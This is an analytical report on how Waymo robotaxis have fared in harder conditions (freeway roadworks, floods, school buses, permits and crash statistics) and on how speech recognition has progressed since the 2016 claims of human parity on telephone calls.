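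Service areas within the older cities also expanded, so the extra cars were not limited to familiar streets. Waymo also opened its San Francisco service to people who had been waiting for access. According to Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California*, passenger travel in driverless taxis in California stayed below half a million miles a month until mid-2024 and was close to five million by September 2025. The public figures do not separate denser service on old streets from service on new ones.

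A forecast of rides is therefore largely a forecast of how many cars Waymo will buy and where it will be allowed to use them, and both can change abruptly. Oh notes that Waymo raised $16 billion in February 2026 and that Hyundai was reportedly looking to supply it with 50,000 cars. If those cars arrived and enough people rode in them, the ride count could return to its earlier exponential trend without any improvement in the driving. Likewise, the slow growth since March is weak evidence that the driving has stopped improving.

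### How California approves an operational design domain

In California, a company proposes its own operational design domain, with a map of the area, in its permit application to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The DMV issues the permit if it is satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk of accident, injury or death. Draft rules from the California DMV (2025) would also require manufacturers to certify that their cars cannot drive themselves outside the domain, and to complete 50,000 miles of driverless testing inside it.

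A second agency, the California Public Utilities Commission, decides whether the company may charge for rides. *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (Huneycutt, 2026) explains that the commission leaves driving safety to the DMV and examines a passenger safety plan, which covers matters such as how riders identify the right car, how they reach support staff and what happens if someone threatens them. To expand into new territory, a company must first get the DMV's approval and then submit a revised plan to the commission.

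Waymo's paid driverless service has grown through four such decisions. In August 2023 the commission approved San Francisco and part of San Mateo County. It added parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula in March 2024, and San José and further parts of the Peninsula in May 2025. In August 2026 it approved the largest expansion, to territory in 18 counties including Sacramento and San Diego. The commission's staff took about seven weeks to review the Los Angeles expansion, counting from the DMV's approval, but almost nine months to review the latest one. When ridership can jump therefore depends partly on how long officials take to review each expansion.

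Approval of a larger area is also limited evidence of how well the cars drive there. San Diego's public transport agency protested against the latest expansion, partly because, after a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025, it feared that stalled cars might block buses and trolleys. The commission's staff set the protest aside. Their task was to check whether the safety plan met existing requirements, and they referred questions about safe driving to the DMV. The transport agency's other objections, about harm to taxi businesses and the lack of local control, were policy questions for a different proceeding.

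The approved conditions have widened considerably. Waymo's first permit for commercial service, issued in 2021, allowed driving on roads with speed limits up to 65 mph and in rain and light fog, according to the California DMV. By November 2025, the approved conditions included freeways and rural roads, all speed limits, all hours, and all rain and fog. The main weather exclusion was widespread snow or ice on the road.

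But the permit describes only the most that Waymo may do. The company reserves the right to narrow its operations at any time, for example around certain road features, at certain hours or in certain weather. The permit allows robotaxis on rural roads at night in heavy rain, but it doesn't show that they already handle those conditions. In Hubbard's data, the area Waymo reports on in California grew from 1,796 census tracts to 6,298 in one quarter, but the public version omits the number of trips in each tract. In the weighted-sum model, this means outsiders know which difficulty groups the permit allows but not their weights.

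### Preparation and remote help

Waymo prepares each area before it offers driverless rides there. This preparation includes making detailed maps that record lanes, kerbs, signs and signals in advance, so the car can use its sensors mainly to detect what is moving or has changed. Someone has to survey the streets first and update the maps when the streets change. In its January filing, Waymo described its technology as "highly transferable" to new places, but committed to validating the system in each new area before removing the driver. Its software will not plan a route that leaves the approved domain, and riders cannot select a destination outside it.

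People also help the cars during trips by responding to requests for advice in confusing situations. These remote agents do not steer, and the software is supposed to decide whether to follow their advice. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. About half worked in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The American staff included a team that deals with collisions, police and towing.

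In California the cars stopped for remote help 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, about four times per 100 rides or once every 206 miles. If the same rate held across the whole fleet in February, each agent on duty would have handled fewer than two requests an hour, so remote staff clearly were not secretly driving the cars. Brooks cites a 2019 target at Uber, which was then testing its own cars, of one intervention by a safety driver every 13 miles. Uber was far from meeting it. The two rates are not directly comparable, because a safety driver intervenes by taking the wheel, while a remote agent answers a question.

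Still, the ride count measures what cars and remote staff achieve together. A ride counts the same whether or not the car got stuck and needed an agent's help. The rate of remote stops is therefore a useful second measure of competence. Hubbard found no improvement in the latest data, with 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters. Two quarters are too few to establish a trend, and a growing service area could hide an improvement on older streets.

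Remote help can also fail. Senator Markey's office questioned seven American operators about it in February 2026. Every company claimed that its system would ignore dangerous advice, but his office pointed to a federal investigation of a Waymo incident that cast doubt on this. The delay between cars and remote staff varied between companies, and each apparently decided for itself how much delay was safe.

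### Crashes compared with human drivers

Crash data provide the best evidence that Waymo's cars drive well inside their domain. In September 2026 Waymo published a comparison of its cars' crashes, regardless of fault, with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance. It covered more than 270 million driverless miles through June in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death.

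Waymo expressed the first result as 841 fewer injury crashes. If that is an 82% reduction, human drivers would have had about 1,026 such crashes (roughly 3.8 per million miles) and Waymo's cars had about 185 (roughly 0.7 per million miles). With that many crashes, chance cannot explain the difference. Serious crashes are much rarer, so the 95% figure is less precise.

The human baseline matters as much as the count of Waymo's own crashes. Waymo uses human crash rates for surface streets and leaves freeway driving out of the comparison. Freeways have fewer injury crashes per mile, so including them would have made human drivers look safer than they are on the streets where robotaxis mostly work. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo suspended freeway driving in all its markets in November 2026.

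Even on surface streets, a citywide average of the human crash rate could mislead in either direction. If robotaxis work mainly in crowded central districts, the average understates how often people crash there and makes Waymo look worse than it should. If robotaxis avoid the most dangerous junctions or stay off the road in the worst storms, the average makes Waymo look better than it should. Waymo knows where and when its cars drive, so it can adjust the baseline. Outsiders would need detailed trip data to do the same, and California's public figures don't include it.

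Another difference is that robotaxis often drive empty, as they did for about 41% of Waymo's miles in California in the second quarter of 2026. An empty car has no occupant to injure, while a car with a human driver always has at least one. This should lower Waymo's injury rate somewhat even if its cars crashed as often as other cars. But it would not protect people outside the car, and the reductions for them were just as large: 93% for crashes that injured pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. The baseline would have to be wrong by a factor of more than five to remove the overall advantage, so moderate errors in matching streets or passengers would change the size of the advantage but probably not eliminate it.

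The comparison is with average human drivers, including drunk, tired and distracted ones. That is the right standard for judging whether robotaxis have made these streets safer. A forecaster asking whether the cars can handle unusual situations as well as a careful driver needs a stricter standard and results from those situations. The 270 million miles include almost no driving on snow-covered roads, for example, because Waymo keeps its driverless cars off them.

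The change in the crash rate over time is also more useful for forecasting than a single total. Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter of 2026, down from 291 in the second, although its cars drove more miles. The rate of 6.0 per million miles was the lowest in the seven quarters for which Hubbard had comparable data. These figures include any contact, however minor, so they are much higher than the injury rates. Collisions per ride fell by about 29%, so the extra empty miles do not explain the whole improvement. Rides fell by 3% between the same two quarters, so a forecaster who tracked only rides would have seen a small decline and missed the improvement in the collision record.

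## What happened when robotaxis met harder conditions

Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets. From November 2025 the company also sold rides on freeways, where its cars repeatedly drove into closed lanes. The cars also had problems with floods, school buses and power failures.

### A year on freeways

Waymo opened freeway rides to some customers in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles on 12 November 2025, the first U.S. service to offer them without a human driver in the car. According to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025), the cars used the same software and sensors as on city streets. Waymo had prepared with simulations and closed-course tests, and said it had trained the system for both "rare" and "inevitable" conditions. It later extended freeway rides to Miami and Austin.

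On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into scheduled roadworks, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it improved the cars' information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. Waymo described these events in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a form it completed for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. It said the software either put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards or failed to recognise the roadworks. SFist (2026) quotes a passenger who wrote that week that his car "blasted through cones" and sped up among construction trucks while police chased it.

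Waymo stopped freeway rides and recalled 3,871 vehicles. Because it owns all its cars, the recall was a software update. The update improved the recognition of roadworks, gave roadworks priority over other hazards, and slowed the car whenever it might be in a work zone. Every car had the update by 29 June. Waymo says it returned to freeways on 25 June, but Bay Area passengers had to wait until about the end of July, as Barmann (2026) reported in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*.

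The update did not solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November three cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were running a traffic break, in which police hold back all the traffic behind them. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that the car drove briefly onto the shoulder and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

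On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo suspended freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin the same day, although the order did not apply there. The freeway service had lasted one day less than a year, including a break of about ten weeks in the Bay Area.

Waymo filed a new recall on 19 November. On 30 November, Rivers reported that the company was still working on a fix and keeping freeway rides suspended in the meantime. The DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and has given no timetable. Kelety reports that Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel.

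At first, robotaxis weren't competent enough to handle the harder conditions. The pauses in April and May and the halt outside California in November were precautions, and regulation has kept the California freeways closed to them since.

It is hard to tell how much the June update helped. Waymo's earlier filing lists 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and the new one lists 11 incidents in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The two filings may count slightly different things. The fleet grew by about a sixth between the recalls, but Waymo has not published its freeway mileage for either period. The failure rate per mile may well have fallen, but a tenfold fall would require roughly eight times as much freeway driving in the autumn as in the spring.

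### Why roadworks differ from ordinary freeway driving

A freeway is in some ways simpler than a city street because it has no pedestrians, junctions or oncoming traffic, and its lanes change little for miles. Roadworks remove much of that regularity. Knutsson points out in *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk* that crews move cones, signs and lanes at short notice. A map that was correct in the afternoon may therefore be wrong at night.

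Higher speed leaves less time to correct a mistake. A car at 65 mph covers 29 metres a second, compared with 11 at 25 mph, and needs almost seven times the braking distance. On a city street, a car that cannot interpret the scene can usually stop and wait for remote help. Stopping in a freeway lane is dangerous, so Waymo designed its cars to leave by an exit and find a safe place on a nearby road. The software therefore has to choose between the risk of stopping and the risk of driving on, and in May it sometimes made the wrong choice.

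Waymo responded to the May incidents by saying that its cars safely navigate construction zones more than 10,000 times a day. At that rate, they would have passed about 380,000 zones in the 38 days of the spring incidents. Thirteen failures would be one in 29,000, a success rate above 99.99%. But the figure counts a few cones beside a city street together with closed freeway lanes. If one encounter in a thousand was with a freeway closure, the cars met 380 closures and entered 13, a failure rate of 3.4%. The one-in-a-thousand share is invented, but it shows how a high overall success rate can hide a poor result in the hardest cases.

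### Floods, snow and power failures

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. That day Waymo used weather controls and map changes to stop its cars from driving when and where faster roads had a high risk of flooding. It recalled 3,791 vehicles, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) lists these restrictions as an interim remedy while Waymo developed a permanent one.

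The interim remedy set the weight of a hard group to zero in the weighted-sum model. Waymo's safety record should therefore improve, even though the cars are no better at handling floods. The remedy was a sensible way to protect passengers, but an analyst comparing crash rates before and after April needs to account for it.

In late May Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas. SFist attributes this to extreme weather and to cars driving into flooded areas. The underlying obstacle was again the cars' limited ability to handle such conditions, and Waymo's caution determined how much service it withdrew.

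Snow is different because driverless cars have almost no record in it. Waymo itself proposed the limits in its California permit, so the exclusion of snowy roads mainly reflects the company's caution. It may also reflect a lack of ability, which outsiders cannot assess until the cars drive in snow. That could happen soon in Denver, one of three cities where Waymo opened its service to the public in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). But a winter in Denver will add little evidence if Waymo pauses the service whenever it snows.

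When a power failure darkens traffic lights across a district, as in San Francisco in December 2025, every car there meets the same unusual situation within minutes. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in the Bay Area in November 2025 and, three months later, about 70 remote agents on duty nationwide. If a tenth of those cars had needed help at once, they would have outnumbered the agents. A system that needs help only once every 206 miles on average can therefore still run short of help in an emergency. The service is then limited by what the cars and remote staff can handle together.

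### School buses and hand signals

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped and then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August that changed how the system predicts how other road users will move. After the change, an existing feature meant to keep the car out of the way of buses sometimes misclassified a stopped Waymo as blocking the school bus and moved the car forward.

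Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour and no collisions. It had installed a fix in every affected car by 17 November and filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles in December, but the violations continued. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is examining incidents in Austin, including two from January 2026, one of which involved a bus on a special-needs route. On 9 November 2026 NHTSA began reviewing whether the fix was adequate. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had completed the fix.

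Schools counted 19 school-bus violations by Waymo cars in Austin and six in Atlanta (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026, which may mean that later updates worked. The obstacle was clearly competence, because the cars already had permission to drive on these streets and did so every day.

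The episode also shows that a system does not always improve steadily in every difficulty group. Waymo changed its prediction method, presumably to make the cars drive better, and they became worse at one rare task. That decline would hardly have shown up in the ride count or the overall crash rate.

Waymo's second recall of November 2026 concerned people who direct traffic by hand. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes a collision that occurred after a car followed an officer's directions at an intersection and something then briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall. This was another failure of competence, and Waymo could address it without narrowing its service.

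Both November recalls covered all 4,488 cars, but a recall's size is a poor measure of danger. Robotaxis share software, so a flaw affects the whole fleet, and a single update can remove it.

### What miles without a failure can prove

These failures are rare per mile, which makes their rate hard to measure. Suppose a car fails at a constant average rate of r per mile, and each failure is independent of the others. The chance of no failures in n miles is e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so after n miles without a failure, an analyst can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

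| Miles without a failure | 95% upper bound on failures per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 6,000 |
| 1 million | 300 |
| 10 million | 30 |
| 275 million | 1.1 |

The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announces rules that require 50,000 miles in each phase of testing for a light vehicle, the distance in the first row. A company that completed them without an injury crash would have shown only that its rate was below 60 per million miles. Waymo's comparison implies a human rate of about 3.8 per million, and a car with five times that rate would still have an almost 40% chance of covering the distance without an injury crash. California also requires a structured argument that the vehicle is safe, which is needed because the mileage alone is weak evidence.

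Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND applied the same reasoning to deaths in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The US then had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by that rate). A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

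The first distance, 275 million miles, looked enormous in 2016, but Waymo's driverless cars had covered more than 270 million miles by the end of June 2026 and must have passed 275 million by July. At the November pace of 6 million miles a week, a new company of Waymo's size would cover that distance in less than a year, but would still need 28 years to drive the 8.8 billion miles.

The 275-million-mile threshold assumes no deaths, whoever caused the crash, so reaching it does not complete the proof. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two to about 580 million. Waymo's headline figure for serious crashes combines deaths with serious injuries, so it does not give the number of deaths. The national death rate also includes rural roads and freeways, while Waymo's miles come mostly from cities.

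The formula also assumes that the failure rate is constant and that failures are independent, and neither assumption quite holds. The rate changes because Waymo keeps changing its software, and millions of good miles before August 2025 did not indicate that the school-bus fault would occur. The 13 freeway entries in the spring occurred on just three days, because cars with the same software met similar closures. A long period without failures may therefore mean only that the cars have not met the type of closure that causes trouble.

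Most important for forecasts, n must be the number of miles driven in the conditions the forecast covers. Suppose 1% of 270 million miles were on rural roads in heavy rain. Even with no deaths in those 2.7 million miles, the upper bound would be about 110 deaths per 100 million miles, a hundred times the national average. The other 99% of the miles would not lower that bound without an assumption about how the risks of the two kinds of driving are related.

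Testing only in easy conditions can also miss most of the danger. For example, a car might fail once every 10 million miles in easy conditions and once every 10,000 in hard ones. If hard conditions make up one mile in a thousand, they account for half of all failures. If they make up one mile in a hundred, the car fails about once every 900,000 miles, 11 times as often as its easy record suggests. A company that tested only in easy conditions could collect a billion miles without discovering how often the car fails in hard ones.

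### The cost of each further nine

Engineers describe reliability in "nines", where 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. Each further nine cuts failures to a tenth. In the logistic model, going from 90% to 99% takes 2.4 units of ability and each later nine takes about 2.3, so a system that gains one unit a year needs a little over two years for each nine. The success rate rises by 9 percentage points in the first of these steps, 0.9 in the next and 0.09 in the one after, so a chart of it looks almost flat even though the engineering effort continues at the same pace. Progress can be slower in practice. At the 0.6 doublings a year that METR measured for Tesla's driver-assistance software, a tenfold improvement takes five and a half years.

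Each extra nine of reliability can also take more work than the one before if engineers have to fix causes of failure one by one. Suppose the second most common cause is a quarter as frequent as the most common, the third a ninth, and so on. Fixing about six causes would remove 90% of failures, but removing 99% would take about 60 fixes and removing 99.9% about 600. The work per nine stays constant only if later fixes each deal with many causes at once. Getting better in general at recognising when people have changed a road might do that, since it would help with cones, closed ramps and police officers. The incidents after the June update suggest that Waymo had not yet achieved this for freeway closures.

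Each additional nine is also harder to confirm, because the 3/n rule requires ten times as many failure-free miles. Waymo's weekly mileage rose by about 54% between the second quarter of 2026 and late November. At that rate, it would take nearly three years to grow tenfold.

Simulation and closed courses partly solve this problem, because engineers can stage a thousand lane closures instead of waiting for real ones. Hard conditions can then make up a larger share of testing than they do of driving on the road. But engineers can only stage situations they have thought of, and the staged version has to resemble the real one. Waymo used both methods before it launched its freeway service, and its cars still drove past real closure signs five months after the launch.

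### How fast the domain widened

Robotaxis have spread beyond a few sunny suburbs. Waymo had commercial service in three metropolitan areas at the start of 2025, was also running cars in Austin and Atlanta by that November, and had reached 15 areas by October 2026, an increase of about ten in eleven months. The new areas include places in Florida and Texas where rain is much heavier than in Phoenix. In one week that October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

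Regulation sometimes held Waymo back more than driving ability did. California approved paid service in San Diego in mid-August 2026, and Waymo began opening it to the public less than three weeks later, so its cars and maps must have been largely ready. Its collision rate in California fell to the lowest level in at least seven quarters while its territory was growing. Skill on city streets seems to carry over well from one American city to another, and a forecaster in early 2025 who expected otherwise would have given Waymo's progress too little weight.

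Robotaxis have expanded into new conditions more slowly than into new cities, and some of those expansions have been reversed. Waymo opened freeway service and has since suspended it twice. It entered rainy cities and then withdrew from roads likely to flood. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that expansion keeps bringing the cars into situations they aren't prepared for. Forecasters can reasonably extend the recent pace to estimate how many cities will have robotaxis, allowing for permits and the supply of cars. To predict when a robotaxi will drive wherever and whenever a licensed person can, they need a separate estimate for freeways, floods and snow, and one year of mixed results is a weak basis for it.

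## Speech recognition after human parity on telephone calls

Speech recognition has a decade of results in hard conditions, while robotaxis have only a year or two. In 2016 Microsoft announced that its software transcribed telephone calls as accurately as professional transcribers. Researchers have since tested recognisers at dinner parties, in meetings and on speakers of different dialects, so we can check how much the telephone score left out and how fast accuracy improved in the harder conditions.

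### Word error rate

To score a recogniser, researchers compare its output with a reference transcript made by careful listeners. Scoring software aligns the two texts and counts the words that the recogniser got wrong (substitutions, S), left out (deletions, D) and added (insertions, I). The *word error rate* (WER) divides the total by N, the number of words actually spoken:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

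Suppose a caller says "please call my sister back before dinner on Friday night" and the recogniser outputs "please call my sister before dinner on the Friday light". It has dropped "back", added "the" and replaced "night" with "light". Three errors in the caller's ten words give a word error rate of 30%. Because insertions count as errors, the rate can exceed 100%.

The formula treats all errors alike. If the recogniser had changed only "Friday" to "Monday", the rate would be 10%, but the sister would get her call on the wrong day. The speech researcher Awni Hannun argued in *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* (2017) that users care about how often a recogniser gets the meaning wrong. In his experience, human transcribers made fewer and milder errors of meaning than machines did.

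### Microsoft's parity claim and IBM's reply

The Switchboard test contains about 21,400 words from 40 speakers, who talk by telephone to strangers about an assigned topic. CallHome is about the same size but consists of calls between friends and relatives, who talk about whatever they like. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology used both in an evaluation in 2000, and researchers kept using them for the next two decades.

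*The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) traces the error rate on Switchboard from 43% in 1995 to 19.3% in 2000, 15.2% in 2004 and 8.0% for IBM's system in 2015. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016) reports that Microsoft's system had error rates of 5.8% on Switchboard and 11.0% on CallHome, compared with 5.9% and 11.3% for professional transcribers. The difference on Switchboard was about 20 words in the whole test.

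Microsoft measured the human error rate by including the calls, without comment, in the audio it sent to a commercial transcription firm every week. One worker transcribed each recording and a second corrected the result. The figures are therefore error rates for professionals doing routine work.

IBM doubted the human error rates behind the parity claim, because researchers had long quoted a rate of 4% for this kind of call. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) had three experienced transcribers listen to each passage three or four times and a fourth check their work. The best of the three had an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard, which contains calls between strangers, and 6.8% on CallHome, which contains calls between friends. IBM's latest system had error rates of 5.5% and 10.3%, so it was close to the best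 transcriber on Switchboard but made about 50% more errors on CallHome.

The two companies' human error rates for CallHome differ mainly because of omitted words. Microsoft's transcribers left out 6.5% of the words, most often short ones such as "I" and "and", while its system left out 3.3%. The system wrote a wrong word more often than the transcribers did, at 6.5% against 4.1%. Microsoft suggested that pressure to work fast might explain the omissions.

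A human benchmark thus depends on how carefully people transcribe. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019) cites error rates of 4.1–4.5% for very careful transcription of another set of calls and 9.6% for quick transcription. A system with a 5.8% error rate on those calls would make fewer errors than the quick transcribers but more than the careful ones.

Xiong, Droppo and colleagues at Microsoft later narrowed their claim in *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, the journal version of the paper. They described the human benchmark as commercial bulk transcription and concluded that recognisers were approaching human parity "given sufficient matched training data".

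Machines eventually outperformed professional transcribers on Switchboard. In *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022) had a linguist correct the reference transcripts and changed some scoring rules, including one that could count a misheard "I'm" as two errors. These changes cut the measured error rate of IBM's best research system from 4.6% to 2.3%. Four paid human transcription services had error rates between 4.3% and 13.0%. The linguist could consult the services' transcripts while making the corrections, which probably helped the services if it had any effect.

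Commercial software was also competitive by then. Microsoft's service had an error rate of 4.5% and cost about 3 cents a minute. The two most accurate human services had error rates of 4.3% and 4.8% and charged $2.75 and $1.25 a minute. The parity claim was premature in 2016, but within about six years software matched ordinary professional transcription of this kind of call.

### Dinner parties, dialects and noise

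In 2018 the organisers of CHiME, a series of competitions in recognising speech in everyday noise, set a much harder task, CHiME-5. They used recordings of twenty dinner parties, and used them again for CHiME-6 (Watanabe, Mandel and colleagues, 2020, *CHiME-6 Challenge*). At each party, four friends spent at least two hours in a real home, moving from the kitchen to the dining table to a living room. They talked freely while six devices, each with four microphones, recorded them from around the home.

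The organisers' own system for CHiME-5 had an error rate of 73.3%. The best entry had 46.6%, more than eight times IBM's Switchboard rate of the year before, even though the teams could train on recordings of other dinner parties from the same project.

The organisers also told the systems who was speaking and when, help they would not get in ordinary use. In CHiME-6, a recogniser with simple noise reduction had a word error rate of 61.2% with the speaker turns supplied and 77.9% when software had to work them out. Better separation of the voices lowered the first figure to 51.3%.

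Even these parties were easier to transcribe than some real ones. The organisers banned background television and commercial music to avoid copyright problems, and all the guests at each party knew each other well.

Dialect made a large difference even without a noisy room. In a 2020 study, Koenecke and colleagues at Stanford University tested five commercial recognisers on interviews with Black and white Americans. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) lists the companies as Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft, two of which had set records on Switchboard. The researchers used almost 20 hours of speech from five US cities and matched the two groups by age and gender. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, and all five systems showed a substantial gap.

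The gap was just as large when Black and white speakers said identical phrases, so differences in vocabulary or grammar could not explain it. The researchers traced it to the part of the software that interprets sounds. Stanford Engineering's *Automated speech recognition systems often misinterpret black speakers* reports that errors were most frequent for African American men, and that the gap was wider for speakers who used more African American Vernacular English.

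Noise and foreign accents also caused errors. Hannun noted that the Switchboard speakers were native English speakers, mostly American, with little background noise and a separate recording for each person. He cited a comparison between human transcribers and a recogniser from the Chinese company Baidu, in which the human lead grew sharply on noisy recordings. The transcribers also did worse on non-American accents, probably because most of them were American, so a human benchmark can be as unrepresentative as the recordings. Hannun likened the parity claims to judging a driverless car by its performance in one town in sunny weather.

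### Why the telephone score hid the gap

The training data closely matched the Switchboard test. IBM trained its 2017 system on 262 hours of Switchboard calls, 1,698 hours from Fisher, a similar collection, and 15 hours from CallHome, which contains calls between friends and relatives and made up less than 1% of the audio. Of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test, 36 also appeared in the training data, some in as many as eight conversations. Saon and colleagues noted that their models were very good at memorising speech patterns from training, so the system had an advantage with these speakers that it would not have with new ones.

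Researchers had also used the same test for 17 years. If they keep the design choices that happen to score well on one set of recordings, the score gradually improves more than the recogniser does. Saon and colleagues therefore tried their system on four other telephone tests that researchers had not used for more than a decade. One version had a word error rate of 7.2% on Switchboard but between 9.6% and 10.7% on these four. Their calls may also have been harder, so reuse and familiar speakers may not explain the whole difference.

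The changes that led to this version lowered the error rate by 8–12% on each of the four tests, and by similar amounts on Switchboard and CallHome. Someone who relied on Switchboard would have underestimated the error rate on other telephone calls but would have been roughly right about how fast it was falling.

A single average hides poor results for small groups. At the error rates in the Stanford study, a test in which one speaker in eight was Black would give an average error rate of 21%, only two points above the rate for white speakers. An average over words also hides how often a transcript is useless. Stanford Engineering reports that the systems got at least half the words wrong in more than 20% of the samples from Black speakers, compared with fewer than 2% of those from white speakers.

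### How researchers closed part of the gap

Hannun doubted in 2017 that more training data alone would solve the problem. A good recogniser for American English needed more than 5,000 hours of transcribed speech, and nobody could afford to transcribe that much for every accent and dialect. Researchers got around this by using data that did not need careful transcription. OpenAI trained Whisper, released in 2022, on about 680,000 hours of audio from the internet and whatever transcripts came with it. Other models, such as Microsoft's WavLM, first learned the patterns of speech from audio without transcripts.

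These models changed what small teams could do in hard conditions. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (Cornell, Boeddeker and colleagues, 2025) reviews 32 systems that nine teams entered in CHiME-7 (2023) and CHiME-8 (2024). Every team used a pre-trained model in some way. The best systems still had error rates above 30% on the CHiME-6 dinner parties, but reached about 11% on short office meetings, where a single device with seven microphones recorded four to eight people.

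Both figures come from a stricter measure than ordinary word error rate. It also penalises a system for crediting words to the wrong speaker or placing them at the wrong time, as *Generating Training Targets for Real-World Speech Enhancement via Close-to-Distant Microphone Projection* (2026) explains. When Cornell and colleagues randomly shuffled the speakers' names in otherwise perfect transcripts, they got an error rate of 114%.

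Cornell and colleagues credit the progress mainly to pre-trained models and to better *diarisation*, working out who spoke when. If the software miscounts the people in a room, it separates their voices badly and the recogniser gets garbled audio. Tuning for one setting could worsen results in another. The system that did best on dinner parties in 2023 counted too many speakers in two-person interviews. Its developers fixed this in 2024 and improved their overall results, even though the competition had added office meetings as a fourth setting.

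Systems built for all four settings did about as well on those meetings as systems built for meetings alone. This is good evidence that the gains did not come only from tuning to one test. But the teams knew all four settings in advance, and Cornell and colleagues recommend that future competitions keep some settings secret.

A large general model was not enough on its own. The best systems in 2024 beat a setup based on Whisper, even though only the Whisper setup had the true speaker turns. Most entries combined several recognisers, which made them slow. One of the most efficient still needed about two and a half seconds to process each second of audio. Nearly all teams also separated voices with an older statistical method that needs no training data, because neural alternatives were less reliable. *Generating Training Targets for Real-World Speech Enhancement via Close-to-Distant Microphone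 Projection* describes a newer method that, when given the speaker turns, lowered error on the two CHiME-6 test sets by only 2.8% and 4.6% compared with the older one.

Diarisation has improved more. In *Nemotron 3 Diarization*, Medennikov, Park and colleagues (2026) tested a new model from the chip company NVIDIA on live transcription of meetings recorded by one distant microphone. On AMI, a set of English office meetings from 2005, the error rate was 34.1% with NVIDIA's previous model and 21.2% with the new one. When the same recogniser was given the true speaker turns, the error rate was 17.8%. The new model therefore removed about four-fifths of the error caused by imperfect diarisation, and most of the remaining error came from recognising the words.

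NVIDIA dealt with the shortage of real data by simulating conversations. It trained the model on about 10,000 hours of real conversations, only half of them labelled by people, and about 82,600 hours of simulated ones, made by mixing recordings of separate speakers. Training without the simulated conversations raised the diarisation error from 10.4% to 13.4%, more than any other change the researchers tried.

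### Error rates by condition and language

| Condition | Error rate | Errors counted |
|---|---|---|
| Calls between strangers, best research system (2022) | 2.3% | Words |
| Calls between strangers, best commercial service (2022) | 4.5% | Words |
| Office meetings, seven microphones (2024) | About 11% | Words, speakers and timing |
| AMI office meetings, one distant microphone, live (2026) | 21% | Words, speakers and timing |
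| Office meetings from CHiME-8, one distant microphone, live (2026) | 32% | Words, speakers and timing |
| Dinner parties, 24 microphones (2024) | Above 30% | Words, speakers and timing |

The telephone figures use the corrected transcripts, and the others count more kinds of error, so the table somewhat exaggerates the differences between conditions. Error rates also depend on equipment and processing time. For the same kind of office meeting, the rate is about 11% for a slow system with seven microphones and 32% for a live system with one microphone.

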